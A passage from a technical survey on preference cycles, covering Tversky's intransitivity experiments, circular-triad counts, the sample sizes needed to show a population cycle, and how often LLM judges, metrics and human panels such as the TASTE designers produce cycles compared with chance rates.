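Researchers have fitted such mixtures to the sushi data that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison. In *BayesMallows* (2019), a guide to software for these models, Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues tried dividing about 5,000 people into between one and ten groups. They measured the distance between rankings by how many places each item moves, instead of by the number of reversed pairs. Adding groups beyond about five did little to reduce the total distance between people and their group's ranking, although they described the result as "not clear-cut". An earlier analysis,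 *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014), presented six groups, but Sørensen and colleagues found a software bug that had affected its results somewhat.

The five groups have different tastes. Sea urchin comes second in two groups and last in the other three, while fatty tuna comes first in four groups and sixth in the other. Panels of five drawn from the same data still had a cycle rate of only 0.107, slightly lower than the designers' rate, so a low cycle rate does not rule out distinct groups.

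The sushi groups are weaker evidence than a clear set of factions would be. People's tastes may vary gradually, in which case the software has divided a continuous range into five parts. Several groups also share preferences, such as a liking for fatty tuna. But the data show that there can be sizeable differences between groups even when there are few cycles.

Fitting a mixture to *TASTE* would be harder. All the sushi raters ranked the same ten items, while each *TASTE* prompt has four new images and only five rankings. Estimating two reference rankings from five raters would mostly fit noise. But the same four image generators are used for every prompt, so the researcher could assume that each designer stays in one group across prompts and that each group has a fairly stable preference among the generators. The researcher could then fit a single Mallows model and a mixture to half the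 prompts and see which better predicts the rankings on the other half. The comparison needs separate prompts because a model with more groups will always fit the data used to build it at least as well.

### What *TASTE* supports

The *TASTE* results are consistent with a weak shared ordering, and they rule out some kinds of faction. If three designers on each panel had opposed the other two on everything, with equal noise, mean tau would have been negative, but it was positive on every criterion. If three factions with rotated rankings always produced a cycle, they could have been present on at most about one prompt in nine.

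The published results don't rule out two factions that agree on some pairs of images and disagree on others. Zhu and colleagues advise training a single model on the designers' combined preferences because they believe there are no factions for separate models to learn. The cycle rates are not enough to justify that advice. The rankings are public and identify each designer across all the prompts on a panel, so other researchers can calculate tau for each pair of designers and test for stable groups.

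## How can a real cycle be told from sampling noise?

The majority preferences of the *TASTE* panels formed a cycle on 84 of 720 prompts. Any one of those cycles might exist among designers in general, or it might result from which five designers happened to be on the panel. A circular triad in one rater's choices could likewise come from a real preference or from a careless click. To tell the difference, researchers need one rater to repeat the same choices many times, or many raters to judge the same outputs.

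### How one person's preferences can be circular

Economists usually assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Utility theory gives each option a single value, which rules out cycles. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) challenged the assumption of transitivity with experimental evidence and theoretical arguments, and argued that utility theory therefore can't describe many people's economic preferences, even approximately.

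Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that a sensible rule can produce a loop when options differ in two qualities. His example works equally well with posters:

| Poster | Layout score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a designer picks the better layout when two layouts differ by more than one point, and otherwise picks the better colours. A and B are one point apart on layout, so A wins on colour. B beats C for the same reason. But C's layout is two points better than A's, so C beats A, which completes a cycle even though the designer made no mistakes.

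The loop arises because the designer compares the posters one quality at a time. Someone who gives each poster a total score and always picks the higher one can't produce a loop. Tversky also considered people who compare options on each quality and then add up the advantages. He proved that, with three or more qualities, this method always avoids loops only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. He expected people to rely more on total scores when they see options one at a time. *TASTE* showed images side by side, which may have encouraged designers to compare them quality by quality.

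### Counting circular triads

The usual measure of one rater's consistency comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*. It starts from the number of circular triads, which an analyst can work out from how many comparisons each output wins. In any set of three outputs, either the choices form a loop or one output beats the other two. An output with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 sets of three. Adding these up gives the number of sets without a loop, and subtracting that from the total gives the number of circular triads:

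d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Suppose a designer compares every pair of six posters, which win 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. Six posters form 20 sets of three. In 10 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 17 of these sets, one poster beats both others, so the remaining three sets are circular triads.

The coefficient of consistence is 1 − d/d_max, where d is the rater's number of circular triads and d_max is the largest number possible. d_max is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of outputs and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number. For six posters it is 8, so the designer scores 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. A rater with no circular triads scores 1. The R function described in R Documentation's *circular* calculates the coefficient and the number of circular triads expected from random choices.

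The comparison with chance matters because a rater who guesses still scores above 0 on average. If a rater tosses a coin for each pair, each set of three posters has a 1 in 4 chance of being a circular triad. Six posters would then contain five circular triads on average, for an average coefficient of 0.375. With four posters the average is 0.5, so a rater who scores 0.5 may seem partly consistent but only be guessing.

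### Four outputs are too few to test one rater

Even a perfect score on four outputs is weak evidence, because coin-tossers often avoid loops by luck:

| Outputs | Choices | Patterns without a loop | All patterns | Chance that a coin-tosser has no loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 32,768 | 2.2% |

Six is the smallest number of outputs with which one rater's choices can rule out guessing at the 5% level. Even with six, the rater must have no circular triads, because someone choosing by coin toss has at most one 5.1% of the time. With seven outputs, a rater can have up to three circular triads and still pass, but has to make 21 choices. According to the software manual, the usual chi-squared approximation may be wrong for fewer than eight items, so researchers with small sets should use exact counts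 or simulation.

Researchers limited to four outputs per prompt can combine results from several prompts. A rater who chose by coin toss would avoid circular triads on four prompts in a row only 2% of the time. Over 80 prompts, such a rater would avoid them on 30 on average, and a rater who avoided them on 38 or more would pass the test. This test is no use for *TASTE*, because the software or later processing may have prevented or removed any circular triads.

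Passing the consistency test shows only that the rater wasn't choosing at random, since a rater who always picked the brighter image would be perfectly consistent. Failing doesn't prove carelessness either, because a designer who followed the layout rule would make the same cycle every time. Researchers can tell a careless rater from one following a rule by asking for the same choices again, because the careless rater will usually make different cycles each time.

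### Weak stochastic transitivity

People asked to choose between the same two options several times don't always give the same answer. Tversky therefore defined a preference by how often a person makes a choice. Let P(A, B) be the probability that the person picks A over B. The person prefers A if P(A, B) is more than one half. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if P(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A, C) ≥ 1/2

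A person with a real cycle violates this condition, because P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A) are all above one half. A person with a steady ranking who makes occasional slips satisfies it, as long as they slip on fewer than half of their answers for each pair.

Tversky tested the condition with five gambles. Gamble *a* offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a slightly better chance of winning, up to gamble *e*, which offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed each chance as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

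He screened 18 Harvard students and tested the eight whose first answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. He mixed in other gambles so that the students would be less likely to remember their earlier answers. One student chose as follows:

| Choice | Times out of 20 |
|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 15 |
| *b* over *c* | 17 |
| *c* over *d* | 16 |
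| *d* over *e* | 17 |
| *e* over *a* | 17 |

Someone choosing by coin toss would pick a given gamble at least 15 times out of 20 only 2% of the time, so each step of this loop is statistically significant on its own. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly. After the experiment, the students said they were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

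In another experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of them for the main test and had them make each choice three times. About 31% of their triples were circular, compared with about 20% expected if weak stochastic transitivity held and the loops came from noise. Tversky showed one student his own loops, and the student said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule that could produce them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

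These experiments show that some people can have repeatable loops, not that most people do. Tversky picked participants who seemed likely to produce loops and designed the options to encourage them. The results also depended on how far apart the options were. In a short test with 36 new students, 13 showed the expected pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning. He also reported that several earlier experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

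### From a panel of five to a population

The same condition applies to a population of raters if P(A, B) is the share who prefer A to B. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the population violates weak stochastic transitivity, even if each member has a consistent ranking.

A panel of five can't provide good evidence of such a violation. As the earlier vote count showed, a loop of three needs at least nine votes, and five consistent raters can supply at most ten. So at least two of the three majorities must be 3–2, and the third can be no larger than 4–1. A 3–2 vote is almost no evidence about which poster the population prefers, because even if the population is evenly divided, a panel of five will favour a given poster half the time.

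Many of the *TASTE* cycles may therefore be sampling noise. In the earlier Mallows example, noise around a single shared ordering produced cycles on 6% to 12% of prompts, so such noise could account for all or nearly all of the designers' 84 cycles.

The absence of a cycle on a small panel is no better a guide to what the population prefers. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, treated national election surveys as populations and drew 10,000 random samples of each size from them. In the 1996 American survey, majorities preferred Clinton to Dole and both to Perot. Samples of five voters had cyclic or otherwise intransitive majorities 3% of the time, but only 29% of the samples matched the survey's full order. Some of the others contained ties, because voters could rate two candidates equally. With samples of 50, intransitive majorities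 disappeared and 80% matched the survey's order.

How often a sample gives the right order depends mainly on how large the population's majorities are. In the 1976 German survey, the two largest parties were only about two percentage points apart. Samples of 2,000 voters had essentially no cycles, but still gave the wrong most popular party 19% of the time. Among French Communists in 1988, who largely agreed with each other, samples of only three voters gave the right order 77% of the time. So even when a panel's majorities contain no cycle, their order can easily be wrong if opinion in the population is close to evenly divided.

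### How many raters would prove a cycle?

To show that a population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a researcher has to show that more than half of the population holds each of the three preferences. The null hypothesis is that at least one of the three population shares is not above one half, and the researcher can reject it only if all three observed shares are significantly above one half. Each share can be tested at the full 5% level, because if the population has no such cycle, at least one share is not above one half, and that share will test as significant at most 5% of the time. A researcher who searches many sets of three outputs for a cycle needs to correct for the number of sets.

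The test needs a large sample because all three majorities must pass at once. With n raters, the standard error of an observed share is about 0.5/√n. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, a share must be 1.645 standard errors above one half, or 0.5 + 0.82/√n. For an 80% chance that all three pass, each can fail up to 6.7% of the time, since three such rates add up to 20%. Each true share must then be about 1.5 standard errors above the passing mark, which adds another 0.75/√n. So each true share must exceed one half by about 1.57/√n.

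If each true majority is 55%, then 1.57/√n must be 0.05, and n is roughly 1,000. At 60%, the margin is twice as large and the researcher needs about a quarter as many raters:

| True majority on each pair | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 6,200 |
| 55% | about 1,000 |
| 60% | about 240 |
| 66.7% | about 85 |

All of these raters must judge the same three outputs. Researchers can't reach the total by adding up prompts, because each prompt has different images. They could instead test whether the image generators form a cycle across prompts. For each *TASTE* criterion, five designers each judged images for 80 prompts, which gives 400 votes on each pair of generators. Those votes could show a cycle in the five designers' verdicts, but not in the views of designers in general.

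### Why consistent raters stop at two-thirds

The table ends at 66.7% because consistent rankings can't produce three larger majorities in a loop. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps, so the three shares add up to at most 2 and can't all be above two-thirds. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) uses this argument to set an upper limit on how often a person who switches between rankings can produce a loop. A population reaches the two-thirds limit only if it divides equally between ABC, BCA and CAB, as the three designers did in the first example of a Condorcet cycle.

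If raters make a separate choice on each pair, the limit can help researchers investigate the source of a cycle. Consistent raters who disagree with each other could produce three majorities of 60%, but not three of 80%. At 80%, some raters' own choices must be circular, either because they follow something like the layout rule or because they make errors. Rankings can't contain individual loops, so researchers can't make this check if they ask for rankings or convert the choices into rankings.

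### The dispute over whether people have circular preferences

A long argument about Tversky's findings centres on the same limit. Suppose one person's taste changes from moment to moment, so that each choice follows the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB with equal probability. The person will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though the person has a consistent ranking at every moment.

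Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. They argued that researchers should allow for changing tastes by testing whether the three shares add up to more than 2, which is called the triangle inequality test. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say Tversky's conclusion also remained controversial because his analysis did not let each participant have a different true order of preference.

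Whether the student in the table above has a real cycle depends on the test. Any ranking agrees with at most four of the five steps in that loop, so the shares of a person who switches between rankings can add up to at most 4. The student's shares add up to 4.10, but with 20 answers per pair the standard error is about 0.19. The total is therefore only half a standard error above the limit, and switching between rankings could explain it. The student's average preferences were almost certainly circular, but the data don't show that the student ever held a circular preference at a single moment.

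Choices can also violate the triangle inequality when there is no real cycle. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) describes a person who always prefers x to y and y to z, and x to z, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. The shares for x over y, y over z and z over x are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25. They add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2, because the person makes more mistakes on one pair than on the others.

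Later experiments looked for loops too frequent to be noise. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed 11 sets of three lotteries and asked people to choose between each pair on two occasions. In one set, X paid £15 with probability two-thirds and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability one-third and £5 otherwise. About 60% of participants gave circular answers on each occasion. The most common loop was X over Z, Z over Y and Y over X. Butler and Pogrebna say that, under some models, random errors around a fixed ranking can't produce loops more than 25% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal put the limit at one-third for people who switch between rankings.

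This striking result comes from only one of the 11 sets. In the other ten, the share of circular answers was between 4% and 35%, mostly within those limits. The circular answers in the striking set also didn't seem to be a stable habit of particular people. About 34% of participants gave circular answers both times, close to the 35% expected if their first answers were unrelated to their second. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Michael Birnbaum has since argued that changing preferences combined with errors could explain Butler and Pogrebna's results.

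Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to separate preferences from noise using response times, since people usually answer faster when they have a stronger preference. Suppose someone chooses between x and y 20 times, and we list the answers from fastest to slowest. The method accepts that the person prefers x only if, at every point down the list, they have chosen x at least as often as y. Impressions above any given strength then favour x at least as often as y, so the average impression favours x. The researchers assume that errors average zero, but not that they are symmetrical.

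When applied to two existing lottery experiments, the method could identify every preference in about 21% of the possible loops in the larger one (60 participants) and 54% in the smaller one (30 participants). Of those, 19% in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller were actual loops. As in Tversky's experiments, the actual loops often involved a series of small trade-offs that added up to a large one.

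Sampling noise could still explain some of these loops. The proof applies to a person's true distribution of response times, but the researchers estimated it from few answers, 20 per pair in the smaller experiment. If someone had no preference and answered at random, one of the two options would stay level or ahead throughout a list of 20 answers about 35% of the time. The researchers smoothed the data, which may change that figure. The method identified a preference on 77% of pairs in the smaller experiment, so luck can't account for most of those preferences, but the share of loops due to chance is uncertain.

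The question remains open. Ranyard and Taylor say in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, but more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence from simple lotteries. Most of the experiments described here used lotteries, whose prizes and chances are easy to compare one at a time. People may judge posters or essays differently, so these studies are a poor guide to how often expert raters' choices form loops.

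### Unstable preferences can produce few cycles

Rubinstein and Segal studied people who have no fixed ranking at all. In their model, a person compares two options by taking one random impression of each and picking the better. For example, a designer might judge each poster by whichever detail happens to catch the eye:

| Poster | Quality of the detail noticed |
|---|---|
| A | 4 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 |
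| B | always 3 |
| C | 5 with probability 1/3, 2 with probability 2/3 |

This designer picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A five-ninths of the time. These tendencies violate weak stochastic transitivity. But if the designer makes each choice once, with fresh impressions for each, the three choices form a loop only about 30% of the time (8 in 27). Rubinstein and Segal proved that no other set of three options would produce loops more often under this procedure. They concluded that a small number of cycles doesn't prove that people have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes.

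Counting loops can barely distinguish this designer from someone who chooses by tossing a coin, since a coin-tosser makes a loop 25% of the time. A researcher would need about 700 sets of three choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Memory and the order of the questions can reduce the number of loops further. If the person remembers an impression only until the next comparison, the maximum loop rate falls to 25%. If each option can make only two different impressions and someone chooses the best order for the comparisons, the maximum falls to about 6%. Researchers comparing the consistency of two groups of raters should therefore show both groups the pairs in the same order or randomise the order for everyone.

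The direct way to find this designer's loop is to repeat each comparison and test all three tendencies. The preference for C over A is so slight that this would take about 500 repeats of each pair. No designer could form a fresh impression of the same two posters 500 times, so a researcher may never be able to confirm a weak loop in one person's taste.

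## How often do cycles appear among AI judges and human raters?

Published cycle rates range from 0% to 89%, largely because researchers count different things. Some count prompts that contain a cycle, some count sets of three outputs that form one, and others count outputs that belong to one. The votes may come from people, a single language model, test questions or performance metrics. All of these choices affect how many cycles random guessing would produce. Few researchers report that number, but it can usually be calculated from the study's design.

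### One AI judge and three answers

An LLM judge is a language model that picks the better of two outputs. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. If the judge's preferences are circular, that ranking may depend on the choice of baseline.

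The researchers picked sets of three models and had the judge compare all three pairs of answers to each prompt. LLM judges are often swayed by which answer comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the results. They then counted the prompts on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent, as in a circular triad. Depending on the set of models, the share was between 4.0% and 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 20.9% and 22.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

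A judge that picked at random for each pair would make a loop 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell good answers from better ones, many of which came from stronger models, and relied on biases such as position instead. Position bias would explain a rate so close to chance, because averaging the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position and leaves tiny random differences to decide each pair.

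When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models. Twenty models form 1,140 sets of three, so deciding each pair by coin toss would have produced about 285 cycles of three. But the ranking changed when the baseline model changed, and this can happen without a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 62% of the time. A beats B, and both beat C, but a ranking based on win rates against C puts B first.

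Xu and colleagues therefore compared every model with every other model and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and Chatbot Arena's was 0.863, up from 0.821 with a fixed baseline. For 20 models, that means 13 pairs are in the opposite order instead of 17.

### Longer lists have more room for cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had several newer LLM judges compare four answers to each prompt in RewardBench 2, another benchmark. A prompt counted as cyclic if the judge's six verdicts contained a loop anywhere, and ties counted for neither side. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. (The paper also gives the top of the range as 9% in one place and 6.7% in another.)

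These rates look similar to GPT-4-Turbo's, but random choices would produce far more cycles here. With four answers, they would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time. The judges declared a tie on about 8% of comparisons, and if ties fell at random, the chance rate would drop to about 53%. The newer judges therefore produced cycles at roughly a tenth to a sixth of the chance rate, compared with a sixth to a third for GPT-4-Turbo.

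Counting circular sets of three answers gives a similar result. At most two of the four sets of three can be circular on any prompt, so no more than 4.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's sets were circular, compared with up to 8.5% of GPT-4-Turbo's. This doesn't prove that the newer judges are more consistent, because the older and newer ones judged different answers to different prompts.

*Voting with the Graph* attributes the cycles mainly to random error, but this conclusion depends on the paper's model of noise. A judge could also produce the same cycle every time, like the designer who followed the layout rule. Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributed to the cycles in their study but was not the only cause.

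Almost any judge will produce a cycle somewhere in a long list, so researchers count circular triads as a share of all sets of three. A list of 30 contains 4,060 sets of three, so if only 5% of them were circular, there would still be about 200 circular triads. Chance alone would give a share of 25% whatever the length of the list, so shares are easier to compare between studies. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measured this share for three small open models that compared people in need of housing support, or emergency patients, two at a time. The longest list had 698 families.

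Pokharel and colleagues report that the share of circular triads hardly changed as the number of cases grew. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items, in which the share falls as the list gets longer. But they made their shorter lists by choosing cases at random from the longer ones. A random selection has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full list, so their method would have produced this result even if the judges had followed a Bradley–Terry model.

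They also found that Llama had the fewest circular triads on all four datasets, but its rankings were not the most repeatable. Qwen's final rankings changed least from one run to the next, even though it had the most circular triads on three of the datasets.

### How one verdict can put seven answers in a loop

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval prompts, the highest for an LLM judge. They compared answers from 14 models to build a training set and from another seven to build a test set. The 68% is the share of answers that belong to a loop of any length, so a single verdict can affect many answers.

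Suppose a judge compares seven answers in pairs, and all its verdicts fit the order 1 to 7 except one, in which answer 7 beats answer 1. Answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on down to 7, which beats 1, so 100% of the answers belong to a loop. But only five of the 35 sets of three are circular, or 14%, and only one of the 21 verdicts breaks the order.

Ties raise the rate further. Yu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie and treated it as a preference in both directions. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three answers count as part of a loop. Most people wouldn't call that a cycle, since a judge that can't detect small differences would give the same verdicts.

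Guessing would still produce a higher rate than 68%. An answer stays out of every loop only if all the answers that beat it also beat all the answers it beats. With seven answers and a coin toss deciding each pair, about 96% of answers would belong to a loop. With 14 answers, or with ties, almost all of them would.

Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. When they removed the verdicts that caused loops from the training data, the smaller judges' loop rate fell from 64% to 50.5%, but their agreement with human verdicts rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

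### Questions as voters

An LLM judge can be consistent on every question and still produce a cycle when an analyst combines several questions. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, used scores that ten LLM judges had given to 63 AI systems. Each judge scored every answer separately, so its scores on a single question can't contain a cycle. The researchers then compared systems by majority vote across questions. If system A's answer scored higher than system B's on three questions out of five, A beat B.

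They sorted the systems by ability and divided them into nine groups of seven so that the contests would be close. They combined each group and each judge with 40 separate blocks of five questions, which gave 3,600 cases. The majorities contained a cycle in 34.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 22.3% to 40.8% across groups and was lowest for the seven weakest systems.

Five random rankings of seven systems would produce an average of 2.4 cyclic triples per case. Cyclic triples tend to cluster in the same cases, but a lower bound based on their average and variance shows that at least 52% of cases would have a cycle. Ties between scores would reduce that figure somewhat. So even among systems chosen for their similarity, the rankings from different questions agreed more than random rankings would.

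The 34.7% therefore doesn't measure how often an LLM judge contradicts itself. One system might write better code and another better prose, so different questions could favour different systems, just as the designers who cared about lettering, layout and colour favoured different posters.

### Metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) replaces raters with performance metrics. Its data come from HELM, a project that tests language models on many measures, and cover the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. One model beats another if it does better on most of the metrics.

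On formal logic, for example, the metrics were accuracy, speed and output length, with shorter outputs preferred. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Cycles turned up in 51 of the 57 subjects because the search covered so many combinations. Six metrics form 20 sets of three, and 22 models form 1,540 sets of three, so each subject had up to 30,800 combinations to check, and one cycle was enough for the subject to count. If every metric ranked the models at random, each combination would have a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, and a typical subject would have about 1,700. Even three random metrics would produce a cycle among 22 models more than 98% of the time, and six would almost certainly produce one in all 57 subjects.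 The count of 51 therefore shows that cycles exist in most subjects, but not that they are common.

Gordienko and colleagues also ran a more informative, systematic count. They chose 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics in advance and checked every combination in every subject, almost 200,000 cases. The majorities failed to form a consistent order in 6.3% of cases, compared with 33.4% for random rankings of the same sizes.

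That average combines sets of metrics with very different rates of cycles. Four of the six metrics in this count measured accuracy in nearly the same way. In sets of three metrics where at least two measured accuracy, cycles almost never appeared, because two nearly identical rankings out of three decide the majority result.

When rankings by one accuracy metric, speed and length were combined by majority vote, 19.2% of cases contained a cycle. Random rankings of the same sets of models would produce one in about 18% of cases, so majorities across these three different kinds of metric were no more coherent than chance. The metrics weren't random, but trade-offs between them can produce as many cycles as random rankings do. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate but slower.

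The researchers repeated the check on two collections of results for older machine-learning methods. The first compared six methods on accuracy and two measures of robustness, and 12 of its 63 datasets (19%) had a cycle. That is well below the rate expected by chance, which is more than 32% for six methods and three metrics. The second compared seven methods on accuracy and two running times, and 40 of its 80 datasets (50%) had a cycle, compared with at least 45% expected by chance.

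Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, found no cycles. They tested how well four language models could tell whether a Japanese company's reply to an investor was a commitment, a refusal or something in between. They ranked the models under 45 combinations of instructions, output randomness and metric, and a majority vote across the 45 rankings gave a single order.

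This doesn't conflict with the 51 subjects in *Beyond Arrow*. Four models form only four sets of three, and each pair had only one majority vote to check. Even if all 45 rankings had been random and independent, there would still have been no cycle between 65% and 79% of the time. The majorities were also fairly large, from 60% to 82%. Since three metrics scored the same answers, the 45 votes were not independent, and the result is best read as one case without a cycle.

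### Human panels and elections

Few datasets of human preferences among AI outputs can be used to count Condorcet cycles. Counting them requires at least three outputs per prompt and at least three raters who judge every pair of outputs. Many datasets, such as Chatbot Arena's votes, rarely have more than one label per pair, so they rarely have a majority preference for any pair.

Of the human datasets discussed so far, only *TASTE* and the HPSv2 test set had whole panels judge several AI outputs for the same prompt. Their cycle rates were 11.7% and 6.0%, compared with 21.1% for random rankings. Both datasets contain images, so they don't show how often human majority preferences form cycles for written answers, which LLM judges usually compare.

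A dataset also needs to identify its raters. Suppose it gives only the totals of five votes on each pair of four outputs, and the majority preferences form a cycle on 30% of prompts. If the same five people ranked all four outputs, random rankings would produce cycles on 21% of prompts, so 30% is above chance. If five different people voted on each pair, random votes would produce cycles on 62.5% of prompts, so 30% is less than half the chance rate. Without rater identities, an analyst can count the cycles but can't tell which chance rate to compare them with.

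The human equivalent of a single LLM judge is one person who compares every pair. In the leisure survey that Gehrlein describes, 12% of the young people gave circular answers when comparing six activities, whereas random answers would be circular 98% of the time. People can be far more consistent than chance, but choosing between familiar activities may be easier than choosing between two long essays.

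Elections have a longer record but aren't closely comparable. Niemi's study of university elections, also in Gehrlein's survey, found a strict cycle in one of 18, or 6% (95% confidence interval almost 0 to 27%). With very many voters, random rankings would produce cycles 9% of the time for three candidates, which is within that interval, and 47% of the time for five, which is above it. The number of candidates varied between elections, so the 6% can't be compared with a single chance rate.

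A low rate of cycles in elections also doesn't imply a low rate on a panel of five. Tsetlin and colleagues showed that even a slight lean in voters' preferences usually prevents cycles in a large electorate, while sampling noise can still cause them on a small panel.

### Close contests produce more cycles

In the table, each "case" is a separate set of majority preferences. The chance rates are based on coin tosses for single LLM judges and random rankings for everything else.

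| Source of the votes | Items compared | What was counted | Observed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 answers | Prompts with a loop | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 answers | Prompts with a loop | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 answers | Prompts with a loop | 5.0% and 8.2% | about 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 7 or 14 answers | Answers in a loop, including ties | 68% | at least 96% |
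| Five questions scored by one judge | 7 AI systems | Cases with a cycle | 34.7% | at least 52% |
| Any three of six metrics | Any 3 of 22 models | Subjects with a cycle anywhere | 89% | almost 100% |
| Accuracy, speed and length | 3 to 9 models | Cases with a cycle | 19.2% | about 18% |
| 45 evaluation settings | 4 models | A single case | no cycle | 21–35% |
| Five designers in *TASTE* | 4 images | Prompts with a cycle | 11.7% | 21.1% |

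GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate and the 19.2% rate for accuracy, speed and length are the closest to their chance rates, though neither is among the highest. The highest rate, 89%, is below its chance rate.

Dividing each observed rate by its chance rate helps but doesn't put the studies on a common scale. With a long enough list, both rates approach 100%, so even a careful judge would be hard to tell from one who guesses. The share of circular triads avoids this problem for a single judge.

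Cycles are also more common when the items are closer in quality. Suppose A is better than B by the same amount as B is better than C, and a judge's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. If the judge picks the better item in each neighbouring pair 90% of the time, its three choices form a cycle 2% of the time. At 80% the cycle rate is 7.5%, and at 60% it is 22%, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses.

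GPT-4-Turbo's results fit this pattern. Its rate of cycles was 4.0% for answers from GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B, which differed clearly in ability, and 8.5% for three models of similar ability. The evidence is limited, because Xu and colleagues tested only four sets of models, and two of the four had the same rate. GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't show the pattern, since its lowest rate was for the three most similar models. A judge that can hardly tell answers apart would produce about as many cycles whether or not the answers were close in quality.

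The 34.7% in *Close and Sort* comes entirely from groups of similar systems. Groups that mixed strong and weak systems would probably have had fewer cycles, but the researchers didn't test any.

A judge's cycle rate depends partly on the answers it receives. If a developer replaces the weakest of four answers with one close to the best, the rate will probably rise even though the judge hasn't changed. To compare two judges fairly, the developer should give them the same answers and treat ties the same way.

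## Does agreement above chance make preference labels reliable?

Agreement above chance doesn't make individual preference labels reliable. The *TASTE* designers clearly agreed more than random raters would, but a new panel of five similar designers would probably reverse about a third of their majority preferences.

### How large is a mean tau of 0.152?

Mean tau averages 0.152 across the nine *TASTE* criteria, so two designers put (1 + 0.152)/2, or 57.6%, of pairs in the same order on average. We would expect about the same agreement if opinion split 70–30 on every pair, as in the earlier example. Judging a hundred times as many prompts would make the p-value far smaller but wouldn't raise the level of agreement.

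### Would a second panel give the same labels?

The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological tests, predicts how closely the results of two panels would match. Its input is the correlation between two designers' votes. If a vote for image A scores +1 and a vote for image B scores −1, the product of two designers' scores is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the average product is mean tau. When the labels A and B are arbitrary, the scores average zero, so mean tau is also the correlation between the votes.

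A panel's margin is its number of votes for A minus its number for B. If two raters' votes have a correlation of r, the margins of two panels of k raters have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

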